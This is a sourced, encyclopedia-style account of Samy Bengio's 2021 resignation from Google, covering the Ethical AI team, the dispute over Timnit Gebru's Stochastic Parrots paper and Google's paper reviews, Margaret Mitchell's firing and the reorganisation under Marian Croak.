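# Samy Bengio's 2021 resignation from Google and the dispute over its AI ethics researchers

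## Bengio, the Ethical AI team and Google's review of papers up to 2020

On 6 April 2021 Samy Bengio, a senior manager of artificial intelligence (AI) research at Google, told his colleagues by email that he was resigning. Until that February he had managed the company's small AI ethics team. Its two leaders, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, had both lost their jobs in the four months before he resigned. Google fired Mitchell; Gebru says Google fired her too, but Google says she resigned. Bengio had defended both women, and Reuters' *Google AI scientist Bengio resigns after colleagues' firings* (2021) described him as the highest-profile employee to leave since their departures.

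Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, received his doctorate in Montreal in 1993. In the early 2000s he worked at IDIAP, a Swiss research institute, where he co-wrote Torch, a well-known open-source library for machine learning. According to ICLR's *Samy Bengio*, a biography on the website of a machine-learning conference, he had worked at Google since 2007. He held the title of distinguished scientist and was among the first employees to work on Google Brain, the research group that Google founded in 2011 to develop deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. The biography describes him as "heading the Google Brain team", which is less precise than the press accounts. Jeff Dean, who co-founded the group, headed it in 2017, and Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog* (2021) reported that Bengio managed hundreds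 of people in several research groups.

By November 2020, Dean led Google Research, the division that included Google Brain. Megan Kacholia, a vice president under him, was Bengio's manager at the time, according to *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group* (Grant, Eidelson and Bass, 2021). Gebru and Mitchell reported to Bengio.

It is harder to establish when Gebru and Mitchell each began reporting to Bengio. In *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, published in Wired, Simonite (2021) describes Dean as Gebru's "boss's boss" in late 2018, two months after she started, but does not name the manager between them. Mitchell had been at Google since 2016. Dean let her change supervisors after talks about her position that began in late 2018. Simonite gives neither the date of the change nor the new supervisor's name, but later describes both women as reporting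 to Bengio. Mitchell most likely moved to Bengio then, at the end of 2018 or in 2019.

### The Ethical AI team

Mitchell came to Google from Microsoft, where she had noticed that an image-captioning system she was training would call a pale-skinned person a "person" and a dark-skinned one a "Black person". Google was then new to questions of fairness in machine learning and nervous about them. It had held up its first paper on the subject for months while it deliberated internally, and Mitchell's own first publication there, on detecting smiles equally well across races and genders, took rounds of meetings with lawyers. In 2017 two colleagues who wanted to make Google's AI products more ethical asked her to manage them, and the three became the first members of the Ethical AI team. Alex Hanna, who later joined the team, told Bloomberg that it existed because Mitchell had pushed for it, not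 because Google was feeling magnanimous.

That December, Dean and Bengio went to the first workshop of Black in AI, a group that Gebru had co-founded for Black researchers in the field. It took place in Long Beach, California, alongside the main machine-learning conference, where Bengio was a programme chair that year. The two men talked with Gebru, then a researcher at Microsoft, and suggested that she come to work for Google. Two months later, she and Joy Buolamwini, a student at MIT, published Gender Shades, a study of commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They found the software nearly perfect on white men and highly inaccurate on Black women.

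Gebru hesitated to join Google because several women who had worked in Google Brain told her that it was hostile to women and people of colour, and because Google at first wanted to hire her at a lower level than she thought her experience deserved. She accepted after Mitchell offered to lead the team with her, and started in September 2018.

The team grew to about a dozen people, including social scientists, whom Google's research groups seldom hired. Gebru recalled that she and her colleagues read about 300 applications by hand for two social science posts so that recruiters would not filter out certain groups. The team mainly did research, but Mitchell also wanted it to change products. When members noticed that Gmail's Smart Reply, which suggests short answers to emails, defaulted to "he" if a message mentioned an engineer, one of them raised the problem privately with an engineer on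 the project. Google eventually removed gendered pronouns from the feature. The team also helped persuade the company to limit its face-recognition service to identifying public figures and to sell it only to vetted media customers, at a time when Amazon and Microsoft sold theirs for almost any purpose.

The team's best-known product was the model card, a short document that describes a trained model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which counted Gebru among its nine authors, proposed that anyone who releases a model should attach one. The card states what the developers intend the model for, how they tested it, and how well it did for different groups of people (by race, sex, region or skin type) and for combinations such as age and race. Results for each group can reveal failures that a single score hides. For example, if a smile detector is wrong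 on half the pictures of a group that makes up 5% of the test set, and right on all the rest, its overall accuracy is still 97.5%. A model card would show 50% accuracy for that group and 100% for everyone else. The paper includes cards for two existing models, a smile detector and a system that flags toxic comments. Google's cloud division adopted the format to show the public how its face detector performs on different kinds of images.

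### Complaints to Dean and Bengio, 2018 to 2020

In the autumn of 2018, soon after Gebru arrived, she and another researcher, Katherine Heller, told their managers that a man in Dean's group had been accused of sexual harassment at another institution where he also worked. Gebru and Mitchell raised the case again at a lunch with Dean late that year. They also told him that women in the organisation held lower roles and titles than less qualified men, and that managers excluded and undermined women. Mitchell said she had been denied a promotion because of vague complaints about her personality.

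People familiar with the meeting told Bloomberg that Dean had not heard of the harassment claims and promised to look into them. He disputed that women systematically held lower positions than they deserved and that Mitchell's treatment was related to her gender. Gebru then got a promotion. Dean said the reason was that the hiring committee had not seen her full résumé, an explanation she found dubious.

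In the following months, Gebru accompanied other women to meetings with Dean and Bengio, and passed on written accounts of unwanted touching, verbal intimidation and what the women saw as sabotage by their bosses. Dean meanwhile put the accused man in charge of a significant new research initiative. Dean dismissed him in July 2019 for "leadership issues", according to people familiar with the matter. Google replied that it had opened an investigation as soon as it received reports about the other institution, and that allegations about the man's conduct at Google had reached it only a month before he left. It also said that many of the accounts given to Bloomberg were inaccurate.

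Most of the people who gave those accounts are unnamed, and none of them describes how Bengio answered the women who came to him. He did not respond to the reporters. Most of what is known about his conduct as a manager comes from Gebru, who told MIT Technology Review in December 2020 that he had become "such a huge advocate". She thought his protection was the only reason Google had not pushed her out sooner, and that it had got him into trouble with other leaders.

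Gebru's evidence was Bengio's hiring record. In an internal email that Platformer published in December 2020, in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, she wrote that women seemed to make up "14% or so" of the organisation's hires that year and 39% of Bengio's, adding "from what I understand". In the interview two weeks later she repeated both figures without the hedge. The figures are her own claims, and she gave no head counts, so 39% could mean seven women out of 18 hires or 39 out of 100. But she wrote the email before she lost her job and sent it to a mailing list of Google Brain colleagues, some of whom were well placed to correct her. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google Brain researcher, also told Reuters that Bengio had devoted himself to making the organisation more inclusive.

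Friction over research grew in 2020. That spring Gebru wanted to use a public dataset from Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, to study whether pedestrian-detection software works equally well on people of different skin tones and on people who use a wheelchair or a cane. Google's legal department asked the researchers to speak to Waymo first. Waymo's staff asked why they were interested in skin colour and what they planned to do with the results, and the work could go ahead only after months of meetings. A Waymo spokeswoman said that the company used a range of sensors and methods to reduce the risk of bias, and that it wanted any conclusions to be "reliable, meaningful and accurate". Gebru's exit interrupted the study. When it later resumed, Waymo would decide whether the researchers could publish, although the data were already public.

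Gebru told Bloomberg that when she and her colleagues could not influence Google from within, they sometimes published a paper, which drew attention outside the company and led it to change. Publishing was therefore one of the few ways they could put pressure on Google, and anyone who controlled the team's papers could limit that pressure.

### How Google reviewed papers

Google scientists had to put every paper through an internal publication review before submitting it outside the company. They had to hand in a draft two weeks before the deadline, according to a staff email by Dean that Platformer also printed. Reviewers checked the draft for pitfalls such as the disclosure of trade secrets, and could then approve it, ask for changes or judge it unsuitable for submission. Several researchers told Bloomberg that Google did not enforce the two-week rule evenly.

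In 2020 the company added a sensitive-topics review. Dave and Dastin, who revealed it for Reuters that December, drew on internal web pages and interviews with staff, three of whom said that the policy began in June. It required more people and an earlier start. Researchers were to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before they pursued a listed subject, and not merely when they had a finished draft. The subjects included:

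- the analysis of faces and of sentiment, and the sorting of people by race, gender or political affiliation;
- bias in Google's own services, and systems that recommend or personalise web content;
- self-driving vehicles, location data, home security, insurance, telecoms and the oil industry;
- China, Iran, Israel, religion and COVID-19.

The list included dozens of subjects. Google wrote on one of the pages that "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues. The list covered nearly every subject open to a team that studied facial analysis, bias in Google's products and the detection of pedestrians, though any large company might want advance notice that its staff are about to publish on Iran or insurance.

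Google had scrutinized such work before the policy, as Mitchell's smile paper shows, and Gebru said that public relations and policy staff had previously "watered down" results. The new rules made this occasional obstacle a regular one. Dean called the review confusing when he promised to reform it in February 2021. Mitchell, who was still at Google when she spoke to Dave and Dastin, said that blocking papers on grounds other than high-quality peer review would amount to censorship. On its public website, Google promised its scientists "substantial" freedom.

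### Three altered papers

Dave and Dastin found at least three papers whose authors Google had asked not to cast its technology in a negative light. These cases show fairly precisely what the reviewers wanted, but not how common such requests were, since by Dean's count the company's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the past year.

One paper was about recommender systems, which choose what people see on services such as YouTube. A draft described "concerns" that these systems can promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation, and offer too little diversity of content. Shortly before publication, in the summer of 2020, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges. The authors then removed all references to Google products. The published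 version said that recommender systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content, and it credited no Google researchers.

A July 2021 version of *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) lists Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon as authors. According to a footnote, their employer had decided to withhold their names from earlier versions. Most of what had disappeared by then concerned Google. The case studies name Facebook, Twitter, Spotify and Yahoo, but not YouTube. Some of the criticism remains, as the sentence on accurate information, fairness and diversity also lists reducing addiction and polarisation among the aims that earlier researchers had proposed.

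The second paper concerned AI that understands a foreign language. A source told Dave and Dastin that its authors had softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate after company reviewers asked them to. In the published version, one sentence says that the authors used Google Translate, and a separate one says that part of the method was to "review and fix inaccurate translations". The reporters did not name the paper, but it is very probably *ParsiNLU* (Khashabi, Cohan and colleagues, 2020), which contains those exact words. *ParsiNLU* presents a set of Persian-language tests for AI systems. It has three Google employees among its authors and appeared in the same month as the Reuters report. To build one of the tests, the researchers ran English sentences through Google Translate and had Persian speakers check the output. In the method section of a revised text, which cites work from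 2021, they report that about 66% of the translations needed some form of correction.

The third case is the best documented. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) tested whether a large language model, an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language, can repeat passages of that text word for word. They used GPT-2, a public model from OpenAI, to generate three sets of 200,000 samples, and ranked the samples by six measures of how suspiciously predictable they were to the model. One measure compared the model's confidence with how well an ordinary file-compression program could shrink the passage. If a passage is hard to compress but the model still predicts it easily, the model has probably memorised it. They checked 1,800 high-ranking samples and identified 604 as memorised training text, some of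 which contained people's names, phone numbers and addresses. Larger models were more vulnerable than smaller ones, which was awkward for Google because it was building larger models.

A Google employee called the review of this paper a "long-haul", with more than 100 emails between researchers and reviewers. A draft had described how such leaks could infringe copyright or violate European privacy law, but the authors removed that discussion. On 8 February 2021 the paper's first author, Google researcher Nicholas Carlini, sent hundreds of colleagues an email of about 1,200 words on what he called "deeply insidious" edits by company lawyers. According to Reuters' *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021), he wrote that the lawyers had required the authors to change "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and to delete references to Google technology,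 the finding that the AI leaked copyrighted content, and the words "breach" and "sensitive".

Google denied that its lawyers had tried to control the paper's tone. It said it had no issue with the topic but had edited the paper thoroughly because some legal terms were used inaccurately. That is a reasonable explanation for the deletion of "breach", which has a legal meaning, and perhaps for the passages on copyright. It does not explain "concerns" and "considerations", which are not legal terms.

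The lawyers did not get every change on Carlini's list. The text posted in December 2020 still names Gmail's autocomplete as a model trained on private messages, uses the word "sensitive", and puts the memorising of a person's name and phone number at the "worrying" end of the scale. Authors and reviewers had evidently bargained. The day after the paper appeared, Carlini presented it on Google's research blog in *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models* (2020), a title that uses the lawyers' preferred word, "considerations". His co-authors at the University of California, Berkeley were freer. *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?* (2021), a post on the blog of the university's AI laboratory, BAIR, names copyright infringement and the misuse of personal information among the questions that memorisation raises for regulators.

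In November 2020, Google told Gebru to retract a paper on the risks of large language models. Dave and Dastin could not determine whether that paper had also gone through the sensitive-topics review.

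## Gebru's exit and Bengio's public objection, November 2020 to January 2021

In September 2020, 40 Google employees met to discuss the future of large language models. Two of the company's "responsible AI" teams attended, but according to Simonite, nobody invited Gebru's team. That month she asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written anything about the ethics of such models. Bender had not, and they decided to write something together. Bender brought in a graduate student, and Gebru brought in Mitchell and three other members of the Ethical AI team.

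The subject was close to Google's main business. By October 2019 the company was using its own large language model, BERT, in its search engine, which earned $26.3 billion in one quarter of 2020, as Vice noted. The new paper mentioned BERT more than a dozen times.

### The Stochastic Parrots paper

Bender, Gebru and colleagues published the paper in 2021 as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?* It argues that training these models takes a great deal of energy, and that the people whom climate change hits first are the least likely to benefit from models built mainly for English. It also argues that text from the internet overrepresents young people, rich countries and dominant opinions, so models trained on it pick up prejudices, and that the datasets are now too large for anyone to document. The paper compares the models to parrots because, in its account,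 they learn only the form of language and do not understand it. Readers nevertheless take their output as meaningful, which makes abusive or false text more harmful. The paper recommends weighing the environmental harm and financial cost before building a model, collecting no more data than one can document, and supporting research that does not depend on ever larger models.

The paper surveyed earlier work, with 128 citations by Gebru's count, and contained no new experiments. An academic who saw the submitted version called it "middle of the road". Gebru told Google's public relations and policy staff about the paper before she began writing, and sent the draft to more than 30 researchers, including developers of large language models and people she expected to disagree. In October she mentioned it to Dean, who had just given her a glowing annual review that urged her to work on making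 language software consistent with Google's AI principles. He answered that it was not his area but that he would learn from reading it.

According to a letter that Google employees published on 7 December, Bengio and an expert on the subject approved the paper. Press accounts of the letter differ on the date of approval. VentureBeat (2020) reported that the letter put it in September, while Vice reported that Gebru submitted the paper for internal review on 7 October and received approval the next day. October is more likely, because Gebru and Bender had only begun to collaborate in September, Gebru was still describing the paper to Dean as a draft in October, and Dean later complained that reviewers had received it one day before the deadline.

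### The order to retract

On the afternoon of Thursday 19 November, a meeting with Kacholia appeared in Gebru's calendar, with no subject given, about two and a half hours before it started. Kacholia told her she had to retract the paper by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving, or remove her name and her Google colleagues' names from it. By Gebru's account, Kacholia said product leaders and others at the company had found the work unacceptable, but was vague about their reasons.

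Kacholia then gave Bengio a document listing the paper's faults and told him to read it to Gebru but not to send it to her. He did so on Thanksgiving Day. Its contents are known only from Gebru's memory and the notes she took at the time. She told Simonite that it suggested no specific edits, criticized the paper for treating some topics "casually" and painting too bleak a picture, and claimed that Google had engineered all its uses of the technology to avoid the problems described. Google later said managers had feared she would spread the feedback around the company. That might be a reason to withhold the document, but it does not explain why nobody would discuss the criticisms with her.

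Bengio had carried messages of this kind before. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that when she was trying to become a manager, he had to ask her, on others' behalf, whether she knew that managers could be fired. This time his superior had also overridden his approval of the paper. Gebru recalled that he was "horrified" and said that this was not how Google treated researchers.

Gebru spent the rest of the holiday writing a six-page reply, "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google", in which she asked how she might revise the paper. She sent it to Kacholia on Friday, saying she hoped for a conversation, not just further orders. On Monday 30 November, Kacholia asked her to confirm that she had retracted the paper or removed the names.

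### Gebru's two emails and Kacholia's answer

On Tuesday 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In the first, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future papers. Otherwise she would leave, once she had made sure her departure would not destabilise her team too much. The email was not public, according to Data Center Dynamics. Dean described her conditions more harshly, as a demand for the identity of everyone he and Kacholia had consulted and their exact feedback.

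Gebru sent the second email to Brain Women and Allies, an internal mailing list. In this email, quoted earlier, she compared Bengio's hiring of women with the rest of the organisation's. The full text, printed by Platformer, shows that she also told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because nobody held leaders accountable for the results. More than half of the email was about Google's handling of her paper. She described the retraction order without naming the paper or Kacholia, called it a way of "silencing marginalized voices", and suggested looking for pressure from outside the company, such as from Congress.

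The next evening, one of Gebru's staff wrote to ask her whether she had resigned. Gebru, who was travelling in Texas, then found a message from Kacholia in her personal inbox. Kacholia wrote that Google could not agree to Gebru's conditions and that "the end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects", because parts of Gebru's email to the mailing list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Google had already cut off Gebru's company account. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Gebru announced on Twitter that Dean had fired her over the email to the mailing list.

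Google based its claim that Gebru resigned on her first email. Dean told staff that she had promised to leave and "work on an end date" if the company refused her demands, and that Google accepted her decision. The Next Web (2020) reported that Gebru acknowledged setting conditions and saying that she would otherwise "work on a last date", but denied that this was a resignation. In her view, she had offered to negotiate a later departure, and Google had fired her immediately for something else.

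Kacholia's message supports Gebru's reading. An employer accepting a resignation has no need to bring the date forward or cite misconduct, and Kacholia did both. Vice wrote that California law counts a worker as fired if she gives notice for a certain date and is dismissed immediately. Gebru had not yet named a date, so the rule as Vice describes it does not quite fit her case. It is probably fairest to say that she threatened to resign and Google fired her before she could.

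### Dean's two objections

On Thursday 3 December Dean emailed his staff to explain what had happened. He wrote that the paper was submitted too late for a proper review and "ignored too much relevant research". Neither objection appears in Gebru's account of the document that Bengio read to her a week earlier, though her notes may have been incomplete.

Dean complained that reviewers had one day with the paper instead of the required two weeks. Gebru's colleagues replied that Google applied the rule "unevenly and discriminatorily". The Verge's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai apologizes for Timnit Gebru controversy* (2020) described an internal analysis which found that most approvals came right before the deadline and 41% came after it. Vice gave the same figures but attributed them to the letter of 7 December. Taken literally, the figures mean that fewer than 9% of approved papers were approved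 with time to spare. They are an imperfect test of the rule because they show when reviewers approved papers, not when authors submitted them. A draft approved after the deadline could have been submitted two weeks before it. Neither outlet gave the number of papers or the period covered. But Gebru's colleagues also wrote that Google had approved "numerous papers" that did not meet the requirement.

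Even if the lateness was a fault, it was partly Bengio's. Dean acknowledged that someone had approved the paper before the reviewers responded, and according to the employees, Bengio was one of the two people who approved it. The lateness also cannot explain Kacholia's order on 19 November, because Google had by then had six weeks to examine the paper since its approval on 8 October, three times as long as its own rule required.

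The objection about omitted research is harder to dismiss. For example, Dean wrote that the paper discussed the environmental impact of large models but disregarded later work showing "much greater efficiencies", and that it raised the problem of bias without considering recent ways to reduce it. The published text cites work on energy-efficient AI and smaller models. But it also discusses a model from January 2021, so the authors revised it after Dean's memo and may have added some of those citations then. Gebru said that they had consulted specialists in reducing bias and still planned to work through the comments they had received.

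One of the paper's emissions figures was far too high. Bender and Gebru took it from Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, who estimated the emissions of Google's neural architecture search for a language model called the Evolved Transformer. In such a search, a computer tries out many designs for a model to find a better one. Strubell and colleagues put the search's emissions at 626,155 pounds of carbon dioxide equivalent, or 284 tonnes. In April 2021, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), including Dean, recalculated the figure from Google's records in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* and got 3.2 tonnes.

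| | Strubell and colleagues | Patterson and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware | one machine with 8 P100 graphics chips | 200 of Google's TPU v2 chips |
| Running time | 274,120 hours | 6.8 days |
| Power | 1,515 watts for the machine | 208 watts per chip |
| Multiplier for cooling and other overheads | 1.58 | 1.10 |
| Energy | 656,347 kWh | about 7,500 kWh |
| Emissions per kWh | 0.433 kg | 0.431 kg |
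| Total | 284 tonnes | 3.2 tonnes |

Both sums are arithmetically correct. Each multiplies hours, power and overhead to get the energy, then multiplies that by the emissions per kilowatt-hour to get the total. The results differ by a factor of 88, mostly because of the running time. To save money, Google's researchers had tested the candidate designs on a small substitute task and scaled up only the best ones. Strubell and colleagues assumed full-size training throughout. Their running time works out to 84 hours for every 300,000 training steps, the time the large version of the ordinary Transformer model took on that machine. Patterson and colleagues found that this misunderstanding alone made the estimate 18.7 times too high. The remaining factor of nearly five came from Google's more efficient chips and data centres. Cleaner electricity made almost no difference, since the emissions per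 kilowatt-hour were nearly the same.

Bender and colleagues compounded the mistake by comparing the 284 tonnes with the 5 tonnes that an average person is responsible for in a year. On the corrected figure, the search emitted less than an average person does in a year. They also wrote that Strubell's group had trained the model, but the group had estimated the emissions from published details of Google's search.

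Dean had a point about the energy section, but the correction was not yet public when he made it. It appeared more than four months after his memo and a month after the conference at which Bender and Gebru presented their paper, so they could not have cited it. Google already had the records, though. Three of Patterson's co-authors had designed the search, and any of them could have corrected the number during the internal review. A sentence or two would have been enough, because Bender and Gebru's argument did not depend on that example. Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3 emitted 552 tonnes, almost twice the mistaken figure, although they estimated that Google's own large models emitted far less, between 4 and 96 tonnes. They also credited Bender and Gebru with raising "several legitimate issues".

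Faults of this kind normally lead to revision. Simonite reports that many AI researchers who heard of Dean's complaint found it puzzling for that reason, and the conference's reviewers accepted the paper. The final version was not due for more than a month after the order, according to the employees' letter as quoted by VentureBeat, so there was time to make changes. Google negotiated over revisions at length with Carlini's team and then let them publish their paper that December. The two faults Dean named do not explain why Google refused to let Gebru fix them, though he was right that reviewers sometimes judged a paper unsuitable for submission.

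Who made that decision, and why, remains unclear. One Google employee with experience of the review process told Simonite that resistance grew as research came closer to search and advertising. Others suspected a turf war with responsible AI teams that had closer ties to product groups. Gebru may also have received less patience than other authors because she had a record of confronting managers over diversity, and she doubted that the outcome was only about the paper.

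### Bengio's post and the employees' letters

Bengio objected publicly in a Facebook post, writing that he was "stunned" by what had happened to Gebru, that nobody had consulted him, and that he stood by her. The post is his own account, whereas his reaction to the retraction order is known only through Gebru. It also confirms her complaint that the company had bypassed him. He knew of no resignation, which Vice took as evidence that Gebru had not resigned. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because she had sent her conditions to Kacholia and Bengio might not have seen them. Still, Google had ended the employment of one of his direct reports without consulting him, and he was now publicly contradicting his own managers.

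Many colleagues supported Gebru. In an open letter, Google Walkout for Real Change, the group behind a mass protest at the company in 2018, condemned "unprecedented research censorship" and called for a fully public assessment and stronger commitments to research freedom. Kahn (2020), in *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher*, reported that more than 1,400 people had signed by the morning of 4 December. By 15 December the signatories included more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 outsiders. Some academics began refusing to review Google's AI papers for conferences, which rely on volunteer reviewers.

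On 9 December Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote to all staff. He apologised that Gebru's departure had led some of them to "question their place at Google", and promised a review of the events leading up to it. He did not say that the company had fired her or that it had been wrong to do so, and Gebru replied on Twitter that the message was far from an apology.

On 16 December Alex Hanna sent Pichai and other executives a letter on behalf of the Ethical AI team, "The Future of Ethical AI at Google Research". The team asked Google to invite Gebru back at a higher level, commit publicly to academic integrity and train managers in racial literacy. It also asked Dean and Kacholia to apologise to Gebru. Eidelson and Bergen (2020) obtained a copy of the letter and reported on it in *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher*. The researchers wrote that they had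 "lost trust" in Kacholia as a leader and wanted her removed from their chain of command. The team reported to Bengio, who reported to her.

Google changed the chain of command two months later by putting the team under Marian Croak, an engineering executive who had once asked Gebru for a copy of the paper. The move probably met the researchers' demand about Kacholia. None of their reported demands concerned Bengio, but he also lost the team.

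## The reorganisation, Mitchell's firing and Bengio's resignation, January to May 2021

After Gebru's exit, Mitchell led the Ethical AI team alone and openly criticised Google. She pinned a link on her Twitter page to a document in which she blamed racism and sexism at the company for Gebru's firing. In an email to Google, she called the firing a "really, really, really terrible decision". Google suspended her shortly afterwards, while Bengio was still her manager.

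### Mitchell's suspension

On Tuesday 19 January 2021, Gebru wrote on Twitter that Mitchell's work email seemed to have stopped working. Google said in a statement printed in Axios' *Scoop* (2021) that its security systems had automatically locked Mitchell's account after detecting that the account had been used to copy thousands of files out of the company's network and share them with several outside accounts. Google opened an investigation.

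Kahn (2021) reported in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* that Mitchell said she had used automated software to scan emails for examples of Google discriminating against Gebru. Sources inside Google told Simonite that her script retrieved notes from her own company Gmail account about incidents she considered discriminatory. A person familiar with the situation told Bloomberg that Mitchell was sending emails she had exchanged with Gebru about discrimination to a personal Google Drive account and other addresses. These accounts are consistent with each other and with Google's first statement, since a script that copies years of messages could well produce thousands of files. The dispute is mainly about what was in the files and whether she was entitled to take them.

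Earlier that Tuesday, Mitchell had also criticised Pichai on Twitter for planning to meet the leaders of historically Black colleges, which she called "the tokenism approach". The tweet is unlikely to have caused the suspension, because Google's statement dated the detection to "yesterday", which was almost certainly Monday, the day before the tweet. Kahn (2021) quoted the statement in *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher* before 8 a.m. New York time on Wednesday, so Google had almost certainly issued it on Tuesday.

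Mitchell belonged to the Alphabet Workers Union, which employees had founded that month and which already had about 700 members. The union said it was concerned that Google was retaliating against her. It added in a statement to VentureBeat (*Google targets AI ethics lead Margaret Mitchell after firing Timnit Gebru*) that whatever the investigation found, the "ongoing targeting" of the team's leaders called Google's commitment to ethics into question. For the next month Mitchell could not open her work email or calendar.

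### The Responsible AI centre

Late on Wednesday 17 February, Bloomberg reported that Google was about to put its responsible AI teams under Marian Croak. Google confirmed this the next day in a video and a blog post, *Marian Croak's vision for responsible AI at Google* (Hejazi Moghadam, 2021). Croak would lead a new "center of expertise" within Google Research, with ten teams, including Ethical AI, that worked on subjects such as racial bias in algorithms, the fairness of health software and technology for disabled people. She would report directly to Dean, so neither Bengio nor Kacholia would have authority over the Ethical AI team.

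Croak had been a vice president at Google for six years, most recently in charge of keeping its services reliable, and was known for her early work on internet telephony. Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021) noted that none of her work related directly to ethical AI, although she had written her dissertation partly on the social causes of bias between groups. Grant and Bass's *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (2021) reported that she had already moderated a meeting about the dispute a few days after Gebru's exit, with Dean and Kacholia on one side and researchers and the company's Black employee network on the other.

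Several members of the Ethical AI team told VentureBeat that they learned of the change from Bloomberg's report. So did Mitchell, who was still suspended. "It seems I've been completely erased and my team taken," she wrote in a tweet reproduced in Android Central's *Google hopes appointing a Black woman to lead its AI teams*. Hanna called the decision "a betrayal" because Google had made it behind the team's back and had not addressed the demands in its December letter. That was not entirely fair, since the move did remove the team from Kacholia's management. But the researchers had also asked Google to rebuild their trust, and letting them learn about their new manager from the press damaged it further.

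In the video, Croak said that there was a lot of conflict in the field over whose definition of fairness or safety to use, and that she wanted people to discuss it "in a more diplomatic way". She did not mention Gebru or Mitchell. At a staff meeting the same day, however, she reportedly said that she respected Gebru and that what had happened to her was unfortunate (Silicon Republic, *Google VP Marian Croak named head of responsible AI research*, 2021). Gebru, who had confided in Croak, said it was "incredibly hurtful" to see her legitimise what Dean and his subordinates had done.

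Croak explained at a town hall that Google wanted managers who could focus fully on responsible AI, which had been a small part of what Bengio was supporting. She was right by headcount, since the Ethical AI team had about a dozen people, no more than 6% of Bengio's staff if he managed at least 200. Wanting one executive for ten scattered teams is also a sensible reason to reorganise. This doesn't establish whether Bengio's public support for Gebru counted against him as well. Gebru had said in December that protecting her had got him into trouble with other leaders, but nobody has produced evidence that Google took the team away from him for that reason.

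Bengio kept his other researchers in Google Brain, though Bloomberg's reporters were inconsistent about how many there were. Grant and colleagues wrote in one version of their article on his resignation that he "managed hundreds of researchers", and in another that he "most recently managed some researchers". In May, Bloomberg reported in *Apple Hires Scientist Bengio, Who Left Google in Wake of AI Woes* (2021) that he had "most recently managed hundreds". He probably managed hundreds before February. If he lost only the Ethical AI team, he still did afterwards, and Bloomberg's reporters named no other team that Google took from him.

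### Dean's memo and Mitchell's firing

On Friday 19 February, the day after the reorganisation, Dean sent his staff a memo that closed the inquiry Pichai had promised in December. Google's legal team had carried out the inquiry with outside lawyers, and the company declined to say what they found. Dean wrote that Google "could have and should have handled this situation with more sensitivity", and apologised for that. Much as Pichai had done two months earlier, he also expressed regret that Gebru's exit had led some people to question their place at the company.

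Under the memo's new policies, human resources staff would review "sensitive" departures, and Google would more than double its employee retention staff. Progress on diversity would affect performance reviews and pay for vice presidents and anyone above them. Gebru had complained in her email to the mailing list that nobody held leaders accountable for diversity, and Google was now adopting something close to what she had asked for. She pointed this out on Twitter and added that the company had still not held anyone accountable for its treatment of her. An anonymous employee quoted in Soga TV's *Google rethinks how it handles ‘sensitive’ employee exits* called the memo "a non-apology".

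A few hours later Google fired Mitchell. Zoubin Ghahramani, a research director, and a company lawyer told her team in a meeting called at short notice and gave little explanation, according to a source quoted in The Business Standard's *Google fires second AI ethics leader as dispute over research, diversity grows*. Google said investigators and a review committee had recommended disciplinary measures. In a statement printed in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), it accused her of "multiple violations" of its code of conduct and security policies, including taking confidential business documents and other employees' private data.

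Mitchell announced the news on Twitter. She wrote that Gebru's firing had traumatised her and the team, and that she believed they were "being increasingly punished for that trauma". She later said she had tried to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and to speak up about Gebru. Hanna accused the company of running a "smear campaign" against Gebru and Mitchell.

Mitchell probably did break Google's rules. She said she ran a script over company email, and the source who described her motives sympathetically to Bloomberg also said she sent messages outside the company. Emails about discrimination would very likely name colleagues, which could account for the charge about private data. Google did not publish a list of the "business-sensitive documents", so it is less clear what they were. It also did not say whether it would have fired someone for the same conduct if they had never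 criticised the company. An automatic system triggered the investigation, which makes it less likely that managers went looking for a pretext, but people decided on the punishment.

The reorganisation moved Mitchell's team away from Bengio the day before Google fired her, so he was no longer her manager when it happened. Google had by then been investigating Mitchell for a month, and the executives who planned the reorganisation may already have known that she was likely to be fired.

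### Promises to change the review of papers

Google Research also held an hour-long town hall that Friday, and Reuters obtained a recording. Maggie Johnson, the division's chief operating officer, said some teams were testing a questionnaire to assess a project's risk and help scientists navigate the reviews, and that everyone would have it by the end of June. She said most papers would not need extra vetting. Dean had asked Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor who had joined Google from Uber the previous September, to clarify the rules of the sensitive-topics review. Ghahramani told the meeting that the company had to become comfortable with the discomfort of research critical of itself. Johnson also announced that a consulting firm would examine racial equity in the AI organisation, and said the firm's recommendations were going to be "pretty hard".

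But in one of his February memos Dean gave the legal department a permanent part in handling sensitive research, where it would inform research leaders' decisions. He also promised researchers firmer guidance on Google's "research goals and priorities". A Google source later told Simonite this meant that projects on sensitive or commercial subjects would need more input from lawyers, product teams and other specialists. Some researchers told Bloomberg that the legal department was now involved in their work to an unhealthy degree. Eleven days before the town hall, Carlini had complained to hundreds of colleagues about lawyers' edits to his paper.

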